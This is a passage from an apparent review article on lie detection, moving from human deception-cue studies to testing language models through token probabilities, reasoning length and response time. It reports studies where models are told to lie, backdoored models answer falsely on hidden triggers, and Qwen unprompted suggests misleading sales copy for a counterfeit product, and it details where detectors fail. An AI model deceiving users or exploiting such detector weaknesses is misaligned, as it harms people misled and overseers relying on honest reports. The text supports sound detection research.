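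Levine also thinks that real cues vary with the speaker, the message and the situation. In a 2005 experiment, he and colleagues taught one group four cues that earlier research supported and another group four cues that it had found useless. A third group had no training. The group taught the supported cues did worst at detecting lies, and the group taught the useless ones did best. The researchers coded the recordings and found that three of the four supported cues were significantly related to lying, but in the opposite direction from the literature. The recordings came from only two speakers. Their lies differed from their truths by 0.20 to 0.35 on the cues that separated lies from truths, while the speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.72.

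Testing a cue on new statements from the same people in the same situation would help distinguish these explanations. An overfitted cue should disappear, while a real but local cue should survive that test but fail when the speaker or situation changes. Most experiments on human lying did not test cues on new statements or on different speakers or situations, so nobody knows how much each explanation contributes.

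### Accuracy on the data that built the classifier

Combining cues makes the problem worse. The usual method, discriminant analysis, weights the cues to best separate the lies from the truths in the data. With many cues and few people, some weighting will separate them well by chance. If a researcher then reports the accuracy on those same statements, chance inflates the figure.

Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of the recent studies that reported an accuracy had calculated it on the same data used to build the classifier. In their simulations, this apparent accuracy could reach 84% with 40 participants and 19 cues unrelated to lying. In a more realistic simulation, where each cue had a *d* of 0.27, apparent accuracy exceeded accuracy on new data by an average of 12 percentage points (range 6 to 29) for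 studies of typical size. The excess became negligible only above 320 participants, while the studies in recent meta-analyses averaged 61.

Cross-validation removes most of the error with almost no extra work. In the leave-one-out form, the researcher builds the classifier on all the statements but one, uses it to classify the one left out, and repeats this for every statement. In the simulations, the resulting estimate was always within 5 points of the accuracy on new data. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried it on real statements scored with Scientific Content Analysis, a method that several US agencies have learned. The conventional analysis gave an accuracy of 61.5%, which is significantly better than chance, but leave-one-out gave 51.3%, which is not significantly better than chance.

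Brennen and Magnussen apply the 12-point correction to Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist that psychologists use in court cases, and its accuracy drops from around 70% to 58%. Subtracting 12 points from Hartwig and Bond's 67.9% would give about 56%, close to the 54% of untrained judges. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the 12-point figure is an average from simplified simulations and not a correction for any particular study, so the drop to 56% only indicates how much of the 67.9% might be luck.

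Cross-validation is also limited because all the statements come from one experiment, so a classifier can learn something peculiar to its speakers or questions and still pass. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore prefer to test on a fresh sample. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* reports that computer classifiers identified false weekend plans with 74% accuracy and true ones with 81%, but also notes that researchers do not test most such classifiers on newly collected data.

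### High stakes and clusters of behaviour

Some researchers think the pessimism is excessive. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, argue that the 2003 meta-analysis cannot settle whether behaviour reveals lies. Most of its experiments involved students telling lies that had no consequences, and some had people suppress their feelings while alone. People in these experiments had little to fear or feel guilty about. The meta-analysis also examined each behaviour separately. If fear appears in one person's voice and another's face, each cue will have a small average effect, even though an observer who considers both cues could catch both people.

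There is evidence for both points. When DePaulo and colleagues separated out the experiments with highly motivated liars, the effect was 0.59 for pitch and 0.35 for nervousness. Neither effect differed from zero with less motivated liars. Matsumoto and Wilson cite older experiments in which combinations of behaviours classified 85% of statements correctly, or had a multiple correlation with lying of 0.83. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Innovations in Nonverbal Deception Research* (Farley, 2024) describes newer results from machine learning. A review of 28 studies of facial features found accuracies from 62% to 73%. Another team reanalysed recordings of body movement and reached 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with 53% for human judges. The arms and upper body were more informative than the legs and feet, the opposite of what Ekman and Friesen expected.

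Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis challenges the case for stakes, because it found that motivation made no difference to how well the cues in an experiment predicted lying. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that the analysis concerned combinations of cues, not the single cues examined in 2003. But they recommend using combinations, so the result counts against their view that stakes matter for combinations. In another footnote they accept that adding predictors always improves the fit and that results optimised for one dataset may not hold in another. High accuracies from old, small experiments are therefore their least persuasive evidence. The machine-learning results would be more persuasive if they held for people recorded in a different experiment.

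Levine also objects that the reasoning can be circular. When an expected cue doesn't appear, its supporters can reply that the stakes were too low, and their only evidence for that may be the cue's absence. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure the stakes separately and predict beforehand where the cue should appear. One field trial in international airports at least used a realistic setting. Security agents trained to look for suspicious signs caught 3% of the mock passengers who were lying, while agents trained to question people about the content of their stories caught two-thirds.

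High stakes also make honest people afraid of not being believed, and Fridlund, Patterson and Crivelli point out that a practised liar may be far less stressed. Matsumoto and Wilson suggest comparing each person with themselves, which is a good answer in principle. Matsumoto and Hwang gave short checkpoint interviews to participants with or without a harmful plan, and included some questions nobody had reason to lie about. Brief negative expressions increased when liars reached the questions they had to lie about, but not when truth tellers reached the same questions. Stress from the interview as a whole could not explain that difference, though being asked about a real plan might.

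The same study shows how easily the definition of a cue can shift. Earlier researchers defined a microexpression as lasting 1/25 of a second, and their results were equivocal. Matsumoto and Hwang tried four upper limits from 0.20 to 0.50 seconds. Very few expressions fell within the shortest limit, but the three longer limits separated liars from truth tellers. They justified the 0.50-second limit on the grounds that ordinary expressions last at least two-thirds of a second. Even so, their results support a new, broader cue and need to be confirmed in another sample.

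Both authors declare that they work for Humintell, a company that does research and training on behavioural indicators, and Humintell's *The Latest Science about Behavioral Indicators of Deception* presents such indicators as the basis of all the company's courses on detecting lies. This is a reason to want confirmation from people with no financial interest, though it doesn't make the authors' arguments wrong. Matsumoto has also written that people get better at detecting deception when they train on validated indicators. Three meta-analyses that Levine reviews find that training improves accuracy by about 4 or 5 percentage points, which comes from catching more lies, with no gain on truths. Training on bogus cues can help nearly as much. In one experiment, people who learned cues taken from the test recordings themselves scored 58%, against 56% for those who learned bogus cues and 50% for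 those with no training.

### The dispute over cognitive load

Other psychologists accept that passive observation is unpromising and try to make lying harder. The interviewer may ask for the story in reverse order, ask unexpected questions or encourage the person to say more. A liar, who already has to invent a story and keep it consistent, should struggle more than someone describing a memory. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled the experiments on this cognitive approach, 14 of which compared it directly with a standard interview. Overall accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with the standard one. Accuracy for lies was 67% against 47%, and for truths 67% against 57%.

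The 71% is higher than the accuracy for either lies or truths, so the three averages must use different results or weight them differently. Levine, Blair and Carpenter made a related criticism in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* (2018). They separated the experiments in which people judged the statements from those in which a statistical procedure classified them, and found a much smaller advantage. They also objected that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the least reliable data gave the strongest support for the cognitive approach.

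Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017) that they had combined results for statistical reasons, and that whether a control condition's accuracy is unusual depends on the benchmark. They are right about the benchmark, since an accuracy of 56% is ordinary for human judges but low for statistical classification, which Hartwig and Bond put at 68%. That difference is also why combining the two kinds of experiment is a problem. Vrij and colleagues added that the supposed link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), although with so few experiments a real link could easily miss significance.

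Both sides accept that the approach brings some improvement, but they dispute its size. The improvement is measured against a control condition, so a poor control increases it just as much as a good technique does. Anyone who reports that a new way of questioning a model increases a cue therefore has to show that the ordinary way had a fair chance to produce it.

### Five requirements for a test on a model

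1. **Fix the cue in advance.** Before collecting the data that will count, the tester should write down the feature, its expected direction and the scoring rule. "Longer reasoning" leaves open whether to include refusals, whether to take logarithms and what to do with runs that hit a length limit. Each option is another chance of a lucky result, so the place to compare them is a pilot whose data the tester then sets aside. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) raises the same worry about complications, one of the better verbal cues, because researchers have so much freedom in how they code a statement.

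2. **Report every cue tried.** If a tester measures 20 unrelated cues that all have no effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of cues, known as the Bonferroni correction, brings the chance back to about 5%. This works only if the count includes the failures. Prompts, models and cut-offs that the tester tried and dropped belong in it as well.

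3. **Match the task across conditions.** Honest and concealing answers should come from the same questions, in the same format and under equally demanding instructions. A model that has to play a liar has an extra instruction to follow, and may reason for longer because of that. The tester can check by adding a condition with an equally awkward instruction and honest answers, such as answering truthfully in the voice of a sea captain. If reasoning lengthens there too, the cue is to the awkwardness and not to lying.

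4. **Test on new items.** The tester should choose weights and cut-offs on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. The split has to be by question. If answers to the same question fall on both sides, a classifier can score well by recognising the question. After that come new topics, new wordings of the prompt and other models, because a cue can hold for fresh questions and still depend on one set-up.

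5. **Vary the motive for lying.** Some lies should follow from a direct instruction, others from a reward or a threat in the scenario, and each needs honest answers given under the same pressure. The tester should predict beforehand which motives will produce the cue, so that nobody can blame a failure on low stakes afterwards. Motives matter even for fairly solid human cues. Truth tellers give more details that an investigator could check, but *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found that this difference was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible. Transfer from instructed lies to trained concealment needs a test of its own.

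### Which problems shrink with models

Low statistical power is the easiest problem in the human studies to fix when testing a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.10, a researcher needs about 1,570 lies and 1,570 truths from different people. Few psychologists could run that many interviews, but a tester can collect 3,140 short answers from a model in an afternoon. The same model can also answer the same question both honestly and dishonestly, which removes the differences between talkative and quiet people that make detail hard to use as a sign of lying. A tester can count reasoning tokens without a human coder, but judging theme or style again leaves room for discretion in the coding.

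A tester also needs a variety of questions, which repeats cannot replace. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions, each 1,000 times honestly and 1,000 times dishonestly. Treating all 40,000 answers as independent gives the average effect a standard error of 0.01. But if the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error for questions in general is at least 0.30/√20, or 0.067, and the tester can get below that only by adding questions. Testers need several models for the same reason. A million answers from one model are like a long interview with one person, and Levine's two speakers show how misleading a few individuals can be.

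Selective reporting could be worse in tests of language models than in human studies. An unsuccessful experiment with 100 people takes months of work, which gives researchers some incentive to publish it. An unsuccessful prompt takes a few minutes, and a tester can discard dozens in a day without thinking of them as experiments. Large samples don't protect against this, because a thousand answers per condition make small, accidental differences between two prompts highly significant.

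Tests on language models should be much easier to replicate than studies of people. Research on verbal cues had no direct replication until *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (2018), which repeated an experiment on ferry passengers' travel plans. Anyone who has the prompts and the scoring code can repeat a test on a model within hours, as long as the provider still offers the same version. Once the provider replaces it, a repeat may fail because the original cue had arisen by chance or because the new version behaves differently.

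## Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities are the secondary channel closest to the answer, because the software picks the answer's words from them. Testers have mostly either averaged the probabilities of the words in the suspect answer or asked a further question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second method has usually worked better.

### What a tester can record

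The simplest record is the probability of each token that the software chose. With the main alternatives at that point as well, a tester can calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the model gives "allée" a probability of 0.90 at the French participle in the bakery example, "allé" 0.08 and one other token 0.02. The entropy is then 0.38. Two equally likely tokens would give 0.69, and a single token with probability 1 would give zero. If a random draw picked "allé", the probability of the chosen token would be only 0.08, but the entropy would still be 0.38.

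For a yes/no question, the most useful figure is the difference between two log-probabilities:

x = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.25, x, the natural log of their ratio, is 1.03. If the probabilities shift to 0.55 and 0.40, x falls to 0.32. A model that always gives its most likely answer would say "yes" both times, so only the probabilities reveal the change.

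*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, distinguishes three levels of access. Someone who runs the model can read its activations and token probabilities, and can feed in a finished text to see how probable each token was. Users of some services get only log-probabilities, often just for the most likely tokens. A tester who sees only text has to repeat the question and count how often each answer appears.

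Counting works for evenly balanced answers but needs many more repeats for lopsided ones. If the true split is 70% "yes" to 30% "no", 100 repeats estimate x with a standard error of about 0.22. If it is 99% to 1%, more than a third of 100-repeat batches would contain only "yes" answers, so the tester could not calculate x.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

The best-known test of this kind comes from Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They guessed that a model that has just lied would answer later questions differently, even if the questions had nothing to do with the lie. The version that uses log-probabilities works like this:

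1. Take the conversation up to and including the suspect answer.
2. Add one yes/no question from a fixed set of 48 and record x, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".
3. Go back to the suspect answer and do the same with the next question, so that no follow-up can affect another.
4. Arrange the 48 differences in a fixed order, as a vector x₁ to x₄₈.
5. Feed the vector to a logistic classifier, which multiplies each difference by a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

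P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

The weights come from earlier examples the tester knows are lies or truths. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 1,280 of each from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and kept 30% for testing. They told the model to lie or to be honest, and used only questions that it answered correctly under an ordinary prompt.

Of the 48 follow-up questions, 24 were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no right answer. For some of these, the model had to pick randomly between yes and no, and one was in an invented language. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never answered yes.

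Their main detector used only the words "yes" and "no". On new questions from GPT-3.5 it was almost perfect, and it still worked on several other models without retraining. They then compared it with the log-probability version, using one group of follow-ups at a time. The table gives the AUROC for log-probabilities, with the figure for the words alone in brackets:

| Kind of lie | Questions about lying | Factual questions | No right answer |
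|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| Only about one topic | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.68) | 0.99 (0.55) |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.85 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.81 (0.62) |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.44) | 0.53 (0.57) |
| Other models told to lie | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.78) |

Log-probabilities helped most where the words alone did badly. When the model lied about only one topic, questions with no right answer were nearly useless for detecting the lies from its words alone, but nearly perfect with log-probabilities. These results were striking in 2023, but the models tested are now several generations old.

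The role-play figures are also hard to interpret. In one scenario, the model had to sell a phone with a short battery life, and the customer asked about the battery. The honest version left out the incentive to lie. Because the two prompts described different situations, the follow-up answers might have differed even if the model had been honest in both.

Nobody knows exactly what the classifier detects, but it may just be a tendency to keep lying. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when the conversation contained an instruction to lie but no lie yet, and it missed real lies when they were followed by an instruction to be truthful from then on. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying.

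These results suggest that the method measures whether the model is acting as a liar, rather than whether its last statement was false. This would explain why it does worse when a model goes along with a user's mistake, since that model isn't maintaining a liar's role. It doesn't explain why questions without a right answer work, since they have no false answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't understand why this result carries over between models.

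They argue that the prompt's wording cannot be the cause, because the method also worked on models they had trained to lie without an instruction. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But those models lied when the prompt labelled the speaker "Assistant 2" and told the truth when the label was "Assistant 1", so the label may have prompted them to play a liar just as an instruction would.

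They also report that the classifier could predict future lies from a small difference in wording between two instructions to answer truthfully. It gave a 76% chance of further lying after the first wording and 17% after the second, but the model then lied 1% of the time after the first and 28% after the second, the reverse of what the classifier predicted. This may be a misprint, but as it stands the example counts against their claim.

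Anyone using the method also has to choose a cut-off. One cut-off would have worked for many of the experiments, but some needed a different one, and finding it takes labelled lies from the new setting.

### Mean token probability and reported belief

The unrelated questions need up to 48 extra readings for each suspect answer. It would be simpler if the answer's own probabilities were enough. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this on three models whose probabilities they could record: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They calculated the mean probability of the tokens in a response:

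C = (1/T) × Σ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. The average covers the whole response, including the reasoning. Because it averages probabilities and not their logarithms, a single very unlikely token hardly affects it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 have a mean of 0.60. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.09.

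The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench 300 scenarios with pressures or conflicting motives, and MASK 334 items about known facts and disinformation. Asad and colleagues asked the models each question under five instructions. One instruction asked for an ordinary answer, one for a persuasive correct answer, and three for a false answer that was stated plainly, made to look honest, or given with maximum certainty.

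After answering, the model also rated how likely its answer was to be factually correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer (commitment), each on a ten-step scale. These ratings are answers to follow-up questions, so they serve as a comparison, not as a secondary channel.

Another model, GPT-5-Nano, decided which responses were deceptive. It saw the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but not the ratings. It flagged a response only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead somebody, so ordinary mistakes and openly unethical recommendations did not count. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive responses, where 1 would be perfect). It agreed less well with three other AI judges, matching them on 70% to 82% of responses. The AUROCs therefore measure how well a cue matches GPT-5-Nano's labels, some of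 which are probably wrong.

The most informative results come from the two instructions that did not ask for a lie. ThoughtCrime produced almost no deception under them, but on DeceptionBench GPT-5-Nano flagged about half of the responses from Qwen and GLM as deceptive. In one flagged response, Qwen was selling a counterfeit luxury product and suggested a description that would make it seem authentic without stating that it was. The table gives the AUROC for three measures. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when the tester shows it its answer in a fresh conversation and asks whether the answer is correct.

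| Model and benchmark | Low reported belief | Low P(True) | Low mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | – | 0.75 |

In all four comparisons for Qwen and GLM, asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked better than averaging its token probabilities. Averaging worked better for GPT-OSS, but that model rarely deceived without being instructed to, and its score of 0.75 is based on only 33 flagged responses. P(True) is missing for GPT-OSS because the model gave almost no probability to "True" or "False" at the point where the tester had to read it. A tester should check for this before relying on yes/no probabilities from any model.

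The direction of the cue also varied by model. On ThoughtCrime, asking for a false answer lowered GPT-OSS's mean token probability by 0.05 to 0.07 and GLM's by 0.02 to 0.03, but raised Qwen's by 0.02 to 0.04. On DeceptionBench, with all five instructions combined, treating low probability as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-OSS but did worse than chance for Qwen (0.46) and GLM (0.40).

Telling the models to sound certain hardly affected the token probabilities either. Among deceptive responses, the instruction to express maximum certainty raised commitment by 0.14 to 0.41 compared with the instruction to look honest, but mean token probability, which measures how predictable the wording is, changed by at most 0.012. A confident tone may matter more to readers than predictable wording. In 37 of 47 usable comparisons between two deceptive answers, people said the one with the higher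 commitment was more likely to influence them.

Reported belief also has weaknesses. In the counterfeit example, Qwen rated its answer "almost certainly incorrect". Because the answer was advice on how to sell something, "incorrect" may partly have meant that following the advice would be wrong. Qwen also gave the rating just after reasoning about the answer, and GPT-5-Nano used that same reasoning to assign the label. If the reasoning included a statement that the answer was false, that statement could have influenced both the rating and the label.

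Asad and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing the models only the question and their answer in a fresh conversation. With the ordinary instruction, Qwen and GLM then gave their flagged answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, and their unflagged answers 0.77 to 0.81. The low ratings didn't depend on the earlier reasoning or instructions, although something in the text of the answers could still have revealed which ones were flagged.

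### False answers that a model rates as true

Reported belief can expose a false answer only if the model rates that answer as false. To test this limit, Asad and colleagues used published models that other researchers had trained with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. The models had been trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly when the prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the 12 combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyse.

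Two of the models that reacted to a woman's name had a high average belief in their false answers, 0.84 for the one based on Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 for the one based on Qwen2.5-72B. For the Qwen model, none of the three measures reliably separated false answers from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for mean token probability. In the other five combinations, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.85 for belief and 0.70 to 0.98 for mean token probability, so token probabilities often separated the answers better than asking the model did.

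However, those high figures may come from the trigger rather than the falsehood. The false answers came from prompts with the trigger and the correct ones from prompts without it, and the trigger might make the model's output less predictable. Some of these models still gave correct answers after a trigger, and comparing those with the false answers would help to separate the two effects.

It is also doubtful that these answers conceal anything. GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of them as deceptive, because the models were not told to lie and their reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct. Asad and colleagues conclude that the models that gave high ratings behave as though they believe the false answer. If so, there is no hidden answer to find, and the backdoored models are a poor substitute for models trained to hide something they demonstrably use. Cooney and colleagues found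 that detectors based on log-probabilities did much worse on trained models in general than on prompted lies.

### A hidden fact without a lie

Conversely, a model's probabilities can contain a fact that its answer leaves out, even when the model isn't hiding anything. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed this with three models that can read images. They gave the models computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They recorded the logits, the raw scores from which the software calculates the token probabilities, and trained small neural networks to predict other facts about the picture from these scores.

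The logits of the two top-ranked tokens, in practice "yes" and "no", contained little information about the object's colour. The networks guessed it correctly 16% to 17% of the time, against 12% by chance. With roughly 70 to 80 logits, about twice the number of layers in the model, they were right 75% to 84% of the time, which was about as good as with the model's internal activations (78% to 83%). The same logits also contained some information about background objects that the question hadn't mentioned. The networks guessed the colours of these objects correctly 65% to 73% of the time, against 50% by chance.

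Some of the success with colour was to be expected, because the question often named it. But the networks could also work out properties that the question left out, such as the size of a blue cylinder when the question gave only its colour and shape. With 15 times as many logits as layers, accuracy for colour fell back to about chance in all three models, probably because the networks overfitted.

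In Ekman and Friesen's terms, this is leakage without deception, because a one-word reply has no room for the size of the cylinder. The result shows that a great deal of information from the prompt can survive in the output probabilities, so it is reasonable to look for a concealed fact there. But if a tester trained a classifier to detect "female" from the probabilities behind the bakery model's denial, success would show only that the information had reached the output. The same classifier might work just as well on a model that nobody had asked about gender.

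The method also needs data that a tester may not have. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the same set of tokens for every picture, chosen because their logits were high somewhere in the training data. A service that returns only the top few tokens for each answer would give a different set each time. The networks also learned from thousands of labelled examples, which a tester with one suspicious answer doesn't have.

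A model can also hold a fact internally that is missing from its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They compared their classifier of the model's internal states with three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, that probability corrected for length, and P(True).

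One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. When asked separately whether each answer was true, it gave a P(True) of 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The whole-answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three of eight pairs, P(True) in five, and the internal classifier in all eight.

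P(True) was the best of the three output scores for every model and type of question. But the internal classifier measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best output score, with a gap of 14% for Meta's Llama and 57% for Gemma. A tester who finds no evidence of a fact in the output probabilities therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

Refusals show a similar gap. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) examined trivia questions that a Mistral model tended to refuse. The model's most likely response was correct for 6% of them, but a classifier that used its activations to choose among several sampled responses picked a correct one for 28%. A later version, *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a disconnect between a model's internal state and its external behaviour, and reports that such classifiers transfer only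 between tasks that need similar skills.

Even a direct contradiction between a model's answer and its token probabilities is not a sign of lying. Mondal, Dolamic and Bovet (2024) gave models situations with several possible outcomes. They compared the models' answers to questions about the outcomes with the probabilities the models assigned to those outcomes when continuing the text. The two differed significantly, although the task gave the models no reason to hide anything.

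### What else changes the probabilities

Answer length is the easiest confound to overlook, because averaging over tokens seems to remove it. On ThoughtCrime, GPT-OSS used an average of 485 tokens with the ordinary instruction and 817 when told to give a false answer with maximum certainty. If each response had 100 non-reasoning tokens with an average probability of 0.90, and its reasoning tokens averaged 0.60, the extra reasoning would lower the mean from 0.66 to 0.64 even though neither kind of token had become less predictable.

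The observed fall was 0.056, more than length explains in this example. The mean for the reasoning alone also fell, from 0.69 to 0.65, though Asad and colleagues could isolate the reasoning in only about half of these responses. If length is the cause, mean probability will also fall with length among honest answers, and the difference will disappear when the tester compares only the same part of each response.

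Unusual wording lowers probabilities whether or not the answer is true. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were both correct, but Gemma 2 gave them very different probabilities, even after correction for length. This confound appears as a drop in probability at a few odd words, including ones unrelated to the disputed fact. It should shrink if the tester averages over several paraphrases or makes the model reply with a single fixed word. Some changes of style have little effect, however. Asking for a persuasive correct answer changed mean token probability by at most 0.015 for any model on any benchmark.

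An instruction to lie stays in the prompt while the model writes, and it can change the token probabilities before the model has lied. The unrelated-questions method raised false alarms for this reason. In ThoughtCrime, GPT-5-Nano flagged almost none of the ordinary answers and 64% to 100% of those where the instruction asked for a falsehood. Mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-OSS when all the instructions were combined, but it could have reached this just by detecting which instruction the model had received.

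A tester can check whether the cue only reflects the instruction by calculating the AUROC separately for each instruction. If it does, the score will fall to about 0.5. The tester can also remove the instruction, feed the finished answer back in and measure its probabilities again. *Rift* (2026), which looks for lies in internal activations, controlled for the length of the instruction by adding filler to the honest prompts until they had as many tokens as the lying ones. Its measure still separated lies from truths just as well. This rules out the instruction's length as the explanation, but not its meaning.

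*Rift* also mentions a problem that affects token probabilities at least as much. In its smallest model, the measure didn't distinguish deception from uncertainty unless a lie was compared with an honest answer to the same question. A tester can check for this by including honest answers to hard questions. If they score as high as the lies, the cue reflects uncertainty rather than deception.

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software samples them at those rates, and the average probability of the chosen token is 0.54. At a temperature of 0.7, it picks the first token about 81% of the time, and the average rises to 0.60. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the first token, and the average is 0.70. These differences are at least as large as the effects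 of lying that Asad and colleagues measured.

A difference in temperature shifts the probabilities of honest and concealing answers alike, so it distorts a comparison most when the two groups come from different runs or models. Asad and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 unless a model's developer recommended another value, so the average levels of their three models are not directly comparable. Some software records probabilities after adjusting them for temperature. In the example, that would raise the average at 0.7 from 0.60 to 0.68 for the same output. A tester should record the unadjusted probabilities and keep the temperature the same for both groups.

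## Reading response time and reasoning length

A tester who can't get token probabilities can usually still record how long a model took to answer and how many reasoning tokens it used. These measures resemble the response times that distinguish lies from truths when people answer questions at a computer. Morales and colleagues cite evidence that models generate more reasoning tokens on the problems that take people longer. If lying also requires extra work from a model, testers might be able to measure that work even when the provider hides the reasoning.

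### Why elapsed time is a poor measure

Response time and token count are almost interchangeable on an otherwise idle machine. Morales and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen-3.5-9b and Gemma-4-e4b, locally and found rank correlations between the two measures of more than 0.99 and 0.97. The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, which they accessed through the commercial host Groq. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found a correlation of only 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, also accessed through an API.

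A commercial service processes many users' requests together in batches and spreads them over many machines, so the time one request takes depends on how busy the service is, what else is in the batch and which hardware runs it. Network delays add to this time, and a long prompt takes longer to process unless the service has cached it from an earlier request. A tester outside the company can't see or control most of these factors. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, and could not control how each provider ran its model.

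Delays that have nothing to do with lying don't change the average difference between lies and truths, but they increase the spread. If *r* is the correlation between time and token count within each group, then

d for time = r × d for tokens

If token count separates lies from honest answers with a *d* of 0.55 and has a correlation of 0.37 with response time, the *d* for time is 0.20, and the AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.56. Delays unrelated to lying can only hide a cue, but delays that differ between lies and honest answers can create a false one, for example if the instruction to lie is much longer than the honest one, or if the tester runs all the lies at a busy time of day.

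Measured response time also depends on when the tester stops timing. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the first words of an answer arrive sooner when the user chooses not to receive reasoning text, because the server doesn't send that text first. The model still does the reasoning, and the user still pays for it. A tester who stops timing at the first word of the answer would therefore record a faster response after changing only a display setting.

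### Which providers report the count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report the number of reasoning tokens but hide the raw text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives the count in `reasoning_tokens`, and users can also request a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes `thinking_tokens`, which counts the raw reasoning. No setting returns the raw text, and Anthropic's recent models omit even the summary by default. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini models and gives the full count in `thoughtsTokenCount`. Testers should use these fields rather than count the words in a summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summaries, so their length is a poor measure of how much the original model reasoned.

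The reported reasoning token counts can also be wrong. In a forum post, *Batch Prediction*, a user of Google's batch service describes responses from a Gemini model that lacked a count, although each contained an encrypted signature showing that the model had reasoned. Another post, *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, describes Groq returning a count of zero for GPT-OSS-120B alongside visible reasoning. These are individual reports, but they show why a missing count shouldn't be read as zero. A tester can check a reported zero against the total number of output tokens. If the answer is one letter and the total is 300, the model has almost certainly reasoned.

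Even a correct count depends on more than honesty. All three companies let the user choose how much effort the model should make, and the models also adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. With Anthropic's models, adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages more reasoning, so an instruction to lie containing such a phrase would lengthen the reasoning. Anthropic also says that models tend to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. If the lies come later in the conversation than the honest answers, that alone could make their reasoning shorter. A limit on output tokens is another problem because it cuts off the longest cases.

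Reasoning token counts from different models are not comparable. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues told two versions of the same small Qwen model not to reason before answering. The version built for reasoning still wrote about 575 reasoning tokens on average, while the ordinary version wrote about 24. A tester therefore needs to compare honest and concealing answers from the same version of a model, with the same settings.

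### Longer reasoning in untruthful roles

Morales and colleagues ran the main test of reasoning length as a cue to lying. They wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some required the model to apply a stated rule to a case, some were about facts such as how most people define fraud, and some were about what a person ought to do. Each type included moral and non-moral topics. In the user prompt, they told the model to think carefully, step by step, and then give only the letter of its answer.

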